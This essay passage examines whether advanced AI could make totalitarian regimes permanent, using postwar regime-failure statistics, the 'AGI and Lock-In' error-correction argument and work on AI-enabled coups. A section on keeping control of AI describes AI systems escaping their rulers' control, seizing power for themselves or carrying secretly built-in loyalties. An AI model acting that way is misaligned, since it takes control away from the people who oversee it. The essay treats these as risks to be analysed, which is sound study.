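Chinese police forces that bought more facial-recognition software later hired fewer officers, but they still needed officers. The argument that totalitarian rule could become permanent concerns much more capable AI, which could do the work of police officers, soldiers and officials. No army or police force yet runs without people, so the argument rests on reasoning about what would happen if one did. If that reasoning is right, the failure rates of past regimes are a poor guide to future ones, because every past regime depended on people who could stop obeying.

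### The lock-in argument

80,000 Hours traces the fall of past totalitarian regimes to three causes. Foreign enemies defeated some, including Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. Popular resistance or rival political groups undermined others. Some liberalised or collapsed after a particularly oppressive leader died or stepped down. Advanced AI might help a dictator guard against all three.

A state with far better AI than its rivals might win wars against them, or make threats that nobody dared to test. It could then monitor everyone else's technological progress and attack anyone who began to catch up.

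The change at home would be bigger. Tanks and wiretaps made earlier rulers stronger, but people had to drive the tanks and listen to the recordings, and sometimes they refused. Human insiders also try to guess which side the others will take, so one demonstration that the police fail to disperse can start a wave of desertions. This could not happen with autonomous weapons, which would also still fire on orders in the regime's eightieth year. Levitsky and Way think the Soviet regime, by contrast, weakened as the generation that had fought for it died out.

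As for succession, a dictator could give an AI system control of the army and the surveillance network, and direct it to keep pursuing his aims after his death. The system wouldn't age, and it could move to new hardware as the old machines wore out.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, develops the idea in more detail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people can. A founder who leaves a written constitution has to trust later generations to interpret it. With AGI, he could leave a system that represents his aims in detail, and his successors could consult an exact copy of it whenever a new question came up.

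Error correction keeps the copies exact. The simplest method is to keep several, compare them regularly and restore any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of going wrong between checks, a majority of three copies goes wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. Storing the copies in many places protects them against natural disasters. Finnveden and his coauthors conclude that if the world's main powers set up such an institution and made it strong enough to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They argue only that this is technically possible, not that anyone would do it.

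An even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual failure rate of about 1 in 1.4 million, some 70,000 times lower than the postwar average. No ordinary improvement in policing would achieve that, so the argument has to rest on AI creating a new kind of institution. But error correction also preserves any mistake in the original, because a vote among the nine copies can't remove a flaw they all share.

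Holden Karnofsky thinks that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* has since filled part of that gap.

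80,000 Hours made a rough estimate of the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible
- a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

The result is about 0.3%. The 5% is the chance that a would-be ruler gains a decisive advantage over his rivals and then entrenches himself, and both steps are difficult. If he had a one-in-five chance of gaining the advantage, for example, the guess would imply a one-in-four chance of then entrenching himself. No state has come close to dominating the world. The British Empire at its peak had about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people. 80,000 Hours also expects the rest of the world to resist, which is partly why its figure is as low as 5%.

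A totalitarian government might instead entrench itself in one large country. 80,000 Hours considers this perhaps the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The regime would not need to conquer the world, but it would still have foreign rivals.

### Removing causes from the postwar record

We can test the argument by supposing that AI had completely prevented certain kinds of ending since 1946 and calculating how long regimes would then have lasted. The rates for the separate causes add up to the total rate, so to remove a cause we subtract its endings from the 223 in *all_gwf_periods* and divide the remainder by the same 4,587 regime-years.

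| Causes removed | Endings left | Annual failure rate | Median lifespan | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223 | 4.9% | 14 years | less than 1 in 10^21 |
| Coups, uprisings and insurgencies | 91 | 2.0% | 35 years | 2 in a billion |
| The same, plus elections | 32 | 0.7% | 99 years | about 1 in 1,100 |
| The same, plus foreign invasions | about 23 | 0.5% | about 140 years | 0.7% |
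| Everything except the dissolution of the state | about 5 | 0.1% | about 640 years | 34% |

A perfectly obedient army and police force would therefore have extended the typical regime's life from 14 years to 35. That is a large gain for a dictator and could mean another generation of oppression for the people under him, but 35 years is far from permanent.

It is reasonable to remove elections as a cause of collapse too, because a totalitarian regime does not need to hold competitive ones. Juntas often held elections to leave power before the army split, but a ruler with an automated army would not have that problem. The median duration then rises to about a century, longer than any totalitarian regime has yet lasted.

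To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs an annual failure rate of about 0.07%. For that, AI would have to remove about 98.6% of the postwar risk, which would mean preventing all but three of the endings in the whole record. The breakup and collapse of states alone account for more than three.

How long a regime would last depends heavily on the last few percentage points of risk that AI removes. If AI removed 90% of the risk of collapse, the median lifespan would be about 143 years and the chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.8%. If it removed 99%, the figures would be about 1,430 years and 62%. Nobody can estimate the effect of an untested technology precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Starting with a more durable kind of regime doesn't help much. Even at the 1.2% annual rate of the fifteen communist regimes, AI would have to remove 94% of the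 risk to give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

Most of the regime endings left after the first two rounds of exclusions are rule changes by insiders. Better weapons wouldn't have prevented those, since the people who changed the rules already controlled the weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had an enormous army and police force when he began the reforms that ended his party's rule. So for a thousand-year regime, the claim that AI could hold a government to its founder's aims matters more than AI's ability to control crowds. A living dictator might also change his mind, and he would probably want to keep the power to do so. But if he can redirect the AI system, his successor might be able to as well.

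In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a similar calculation for individual leaders. He used records of political leaders to estimate how much of their risk of losing power comes from ageing. His Cox model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of an event. He found that without ageing, authoritarian rulers would stay in power about four years longer than the average of about 12. The effect is small because most dictators are removed by the people around them. Their risk of losing power is high at first, drops as they get rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of age.

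Caplan, interviewed on the same podcast, had given an ageless Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Over the 65 years from 1953 to 2018, that implies about a 0.34% chance of losing power each year. A ruler with Sandberg's extended average of 16 years has about a 6% chance of losing power each year, and so a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years. Stalin was much more secure than the average dictator, so 2% is surely too low for him. But we can't tell from Sandberg's average how much too low, because it covers hundreds of rulers and the worry is about the safest few.

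Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. One explanation he considers is that modern medicine keeps dictators alive longer, which would already be a mild form of life extension. Another is that they have become better at holding on to power.

### Whether the causes are independent

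Subtracting endings in this way assumes that the causes are independent, so that a regime saved from a coup would afterwards face elections, invasions and insider reforms at the same rates as any other regime. The records can't confirm this, because they don't show what would have happened to a regime if its first ending had been prevented.

The calculation may understate what AI could do, because many rulers who left without force did so under the threat of it, as in Argentina in 1983 and Guinea in 2010. An oligarchy may also extend the vote because it fears a revolt. A regime with no reason to fear its army or its people would make fewer such concessions. If half of the elections and half of the insider rule changes would not have happened without the threat of force, removing them along with the coups, uprisings and insurgencies leaves a failure rate of 1.1% a year and a median lifespan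 of about 61 years, up from 35.

But it could overstate the effect. Rivals who can't use one route to power look for another, which may be why dictatorships that hold multiparty elections have fewer coup attempts. Coups also tend to happen in regimes that are already weak, and a weak regime that survives a coup attempt may soon fall in some other way. If half of the 132 regimes that ended by coup, uprising or insurgency would otherwise have ended another way, preventing all coups, uprisings and insurgencies would lower the failure rate only to 3.4% and raise the median to about 20 years.

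Repression can even create new dangers as it reduces old ones. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he ever falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a disastrous decision more likely, and a disaster gives him still more to lose. In this model, a ruler who crushes every protest becomes more likely to start a war he can't win, so removing uprisings from the record should raise the figure for invasions.

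AI might remove one of the oldest weaknesses of one-man rule, since a dictator whose advisers were machines would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence. This would work only if the machines' advice was accurate and he listened to it.

### Rulers misled by their own systems

In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace doubt that AI would give a dictator accurate advice. He could use it to estimate public opinion from huge amounts of data, without the political risk of open debate or a free election, but the data would come from a society he has already censored and frightened. If he acts on a misleading estimate, his actions produce more data of the same kind, and the error grows. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized* quotes their conclusion that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies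 and fantasies".

Farrell and colleagues accept that AI is biased in democracies too, but people there who discover that hiring software discriminates against them can protest and have some chance of getting it changed. In an autocracy, the people at the top may never hear about the problem.

Yang's experiment, in which an AI censor was least accurate in crises, fits this account. It's much less clear that a badly informed regime falls sooner. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, was one of the worst-informed policies of the twentieth century. Tens of millions of people starved, yet Mao stayed in power until he died. A mistake usually ends a regime only if someone can take advantage of it, such as a foreign army or a faction with troops. If AI had already removed those threats, a badly informed ruler might do more harm without losing power any sooner.

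### Coups with fewer people

Coups ended more postwar regimes than anything else, and AI could make them easier. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. AI that can fight and govern would remove that need. Davidson and his coauthors worry particularly about systems built to obey one leader, loyalties that a developer secretly builds into a system, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

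All of these could threaten a dictator as well as a democracy. Spain's king stopped the 1981 coup by telephoning the army's commanders, but an automated army would have no commanders to call. Anyone who could change its instructions, perhaps a security chief or an engineer, would control the whole army at once.

A dictator could guard against this by dividing control, for instance by requiring three of five trusted officials to approve any major order. But he would then depend on the loyalty of officials again, the dependence that automation was supposed to remove. If he keeps sole control, his regime depends on his own safety and on nobody having tampered with the system. Either arrangement might be safer for him than a traditional army, but some risk of a coup would remain, and there is no record from which to estimate it.

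A coup of this kind would also do little to help the population. The new ruler would inherit the automated army and the surveillance network and could use them as the old one had. If the plotter came from the ruling group, as a security chief would, Geddes and colleagues might count only a change of leader. A coup by outsiders could count as the end of the regime, but totalitarian rule would still continue. This form of instability is therefore much less comforting than the 77 postwar coups might suggest, because it mostly threatens whoever is in charge.

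### Rivals and opponents with AI

A regime's advantage in AI lasts only while others lack the technology. 80,000 Hours points out that a totalitarian government wouldn't have to be the first to invent the technology it needs, because it could reinvent, buy, copy or steal what others had developed. A dictator's enemies could do the same. New technology might also help opponents at home, for example by making it easier to share information.

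Even an overwhelming lead doesn't guarantee control of other countries. 80,000 Hours cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which precision weapons and computing gave the United States a huge advantage over Iraq. But the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein's regime lasted another twelve years, ending only when foreign troops occupied Iraq.

The postwar rate for foreign invasion, about 0.2% a year, may understate the risk to a totalitarian regime in one country. That rate comes from decades when great powers rarely conquered one another, and defeat in war ended many more regimes before 1946. If AI gave some states a decisive military advantage, conquest might become common again, and a dictatorship without the best AI would be an obvious target. A world government would have no foreign states to invade it, so the lock-in argument is much stronger for a world government than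 for a single state.

### Keeping control of the AI

A ruler who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI has to trust it. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who uses AI to seize power would make it much easier for AI systems with other aims to seize power for themselves. He would have to rely on the AI to carry out the takeover, and he couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. But the commenter added that if AI systems captured a country on someone's orders and then handed him the power, that would be some evidence that they were doing what he wanted.

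That would be good evidence about the systems he had on the day of the coup. A permanent regime would need the same obedience from every later version, including versions designed by other AI systems, and in untested situations. It could avoid the risk by no longer improving its AI, but it would then fall behind unless it also stopped everyone else from improving theirs.

The ruler could also lose control gradually. In an interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compared the effect of advanced AI to what happened to English landowners and kings. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly had no part in the vast new source of wealth that emerged. Kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. A dictator whose AI ran the economy, the army and the police might likewise keep his title but gradually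 lose influence over all three. Japan's emperors kept their throne throughout the Tokugawa period while the shoguns governed.

History has one fairly close precedent for replacing unreliable soldiers with supposedly reliable ones. Medieval Muslim rulers bought enslaved boys from distant countries and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, partly because they had no local families or allies to divide their loyalty. In 1250, Egypt's mamluks killed the sultan, then ruled the country until 1517. The comparison fails if AI systems have no aims of their own, though the sultans also believed their soldiers would have no competing interests.

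Even a small risk from any of these dangers would matter over centuries. Suppose the AI had a 0.1% chance each year of escaping its ruler's control or failing disastrously. Even if every other danger had disappeared, the regime would have at most a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If postwar regimes had faced the same additional risk, it would have caused about five endings among more than two hundred, and researchers would hardly have noticed it.

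AI failures might also affect a whole system at once. A human army contains thousands of people with different loyalties, so usually only parts of it fail at a time. An automated army might run on many copies of the same software, and a flaw, a cyberattack or a hidden instruction could affect them all in a day. Decades without trouble would then be weak evidence of safety, as they were for the communist regimes of Eastern Europe that fell in 1989.

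### Which past cases are similar enough

All the figures in the cause-removal table start from postwar autocracies, and someone who believes the lock-in argument can object that these are the wrong cases. The choice of cases greatly changes the estimate. A future communist state with advanced AI would have a less than 1% chance of lasting a century at the rate for all postwar autocracies, 18% at that for dominant-party regimes, 30% at that for communist regimes, and 71% at that for empires. Such a state belongs in at least the first three groups and might belong in the fourth.

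Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and usually see it as a difficulty for defining probability as a frequency in past cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that it also affects the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

Nearly all published estimates of permanent totalitarian rule are degrees of belief rather than frequencies, including Caplan's 5% and the three guesses behind the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. People who offer such numbers still have to choose a reference class. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this point about medicine, where another philosopher had proposed treating a patient's chances as degrees of belief to avoid the problem. Devanesan replies that a doctor still has to decide which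 facts should constrain the belief, and that this is the reference class problem again. Caplan faced the same decision when he chose between 0.1% and 25% based on how many countries he expected there to be.

Better data would help less here than in most fields, because the first totalitarian regime with an automated army would be a single case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem of choosing which group of cases to base a prediction on for someone who makes many predictions at once, as a hospital or an insurer does. They say these methods can't solve it for an individual case.

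People may choose whichever reference class gives the answer they already favour. *By what metric do you judge a reference class?*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, points out that this is almost always possible, because everything has endless properties. The writer's friend Josh, for example, is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe, and each of these puts him in a different class.

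Forecasters have argued for years about how far to trust past cases when the new one seems different. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularized the term "outside view", illustrated it with a textbook he helped to write. His team expected to finish in about two years, until one member recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book ended up taking eight years. The lesson was to start with how similar projects had turned out (the outside view) and to be suspicious of reasoning from the details of one's own (the inside view).

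Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, accepts this method for cases like textbooks, where the new project closely resembles the old ones. He objects to using it for something that works differently, because the choice of reference class then determines the forecast, and each side picks its own. A sceptic can answer that people often believe their own case is exceptional. Hitler's supporters, for example, had reasons to think that the Reich would last a thousand years.

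The fall of communism in Eastern Europe doesn't favour either side. The outside view would have missed it, and so did Kirkpatrick, who reasoned from how communist rule worked. Asking more specifically what kept each regime in power, and whether that could change, would have helped.

Coups, uprisings and insurgencies succeed when enough soldiers, police and officials change sides or stand aside. Past cases are therefore good evidence about these endings only if the future regime would also depend on such people. At first it almost certainly would. A government with excellent surveillance but human soldiers is still an ordinary autocracy in this respect, so the postwar rates of collapse for its type are a reasonable starting point. Those rates become less relevant as machines take over more of the work, and they would be very weak evidence if the army and police ever ran without people.

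For other causes of collapse, the relevance of the postwar record depends on different conditions. The record on foreign invasion is relevant only if the regime has rivals strong enough to defeat it, so it applies to a single country but not to a world government. The record on rule changes by insiders is relevant if someone inside has both the authority to change course and a reason to want to. Automating the army changes neither, and at the postwar rate, rule changes by insiders alone would leave a regime with only a 2% chance of lasting a thousand years. To do better, the regime would need an AI system that nobody, including later rulers, could redirect, which is the part of the lock-in argument with the least historical evidence.

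A few past regimes had an armed force that didn't depend on their own people's obedience. The communist governments of East Germany, Hungary and Czechoslovakia could rely on Soviet troops, so the loyalty of local soldiers and police mattered less. All three governments lasted more than forty years, then collapsed within about a year once Soviet leaders were no longer willing to send troops.
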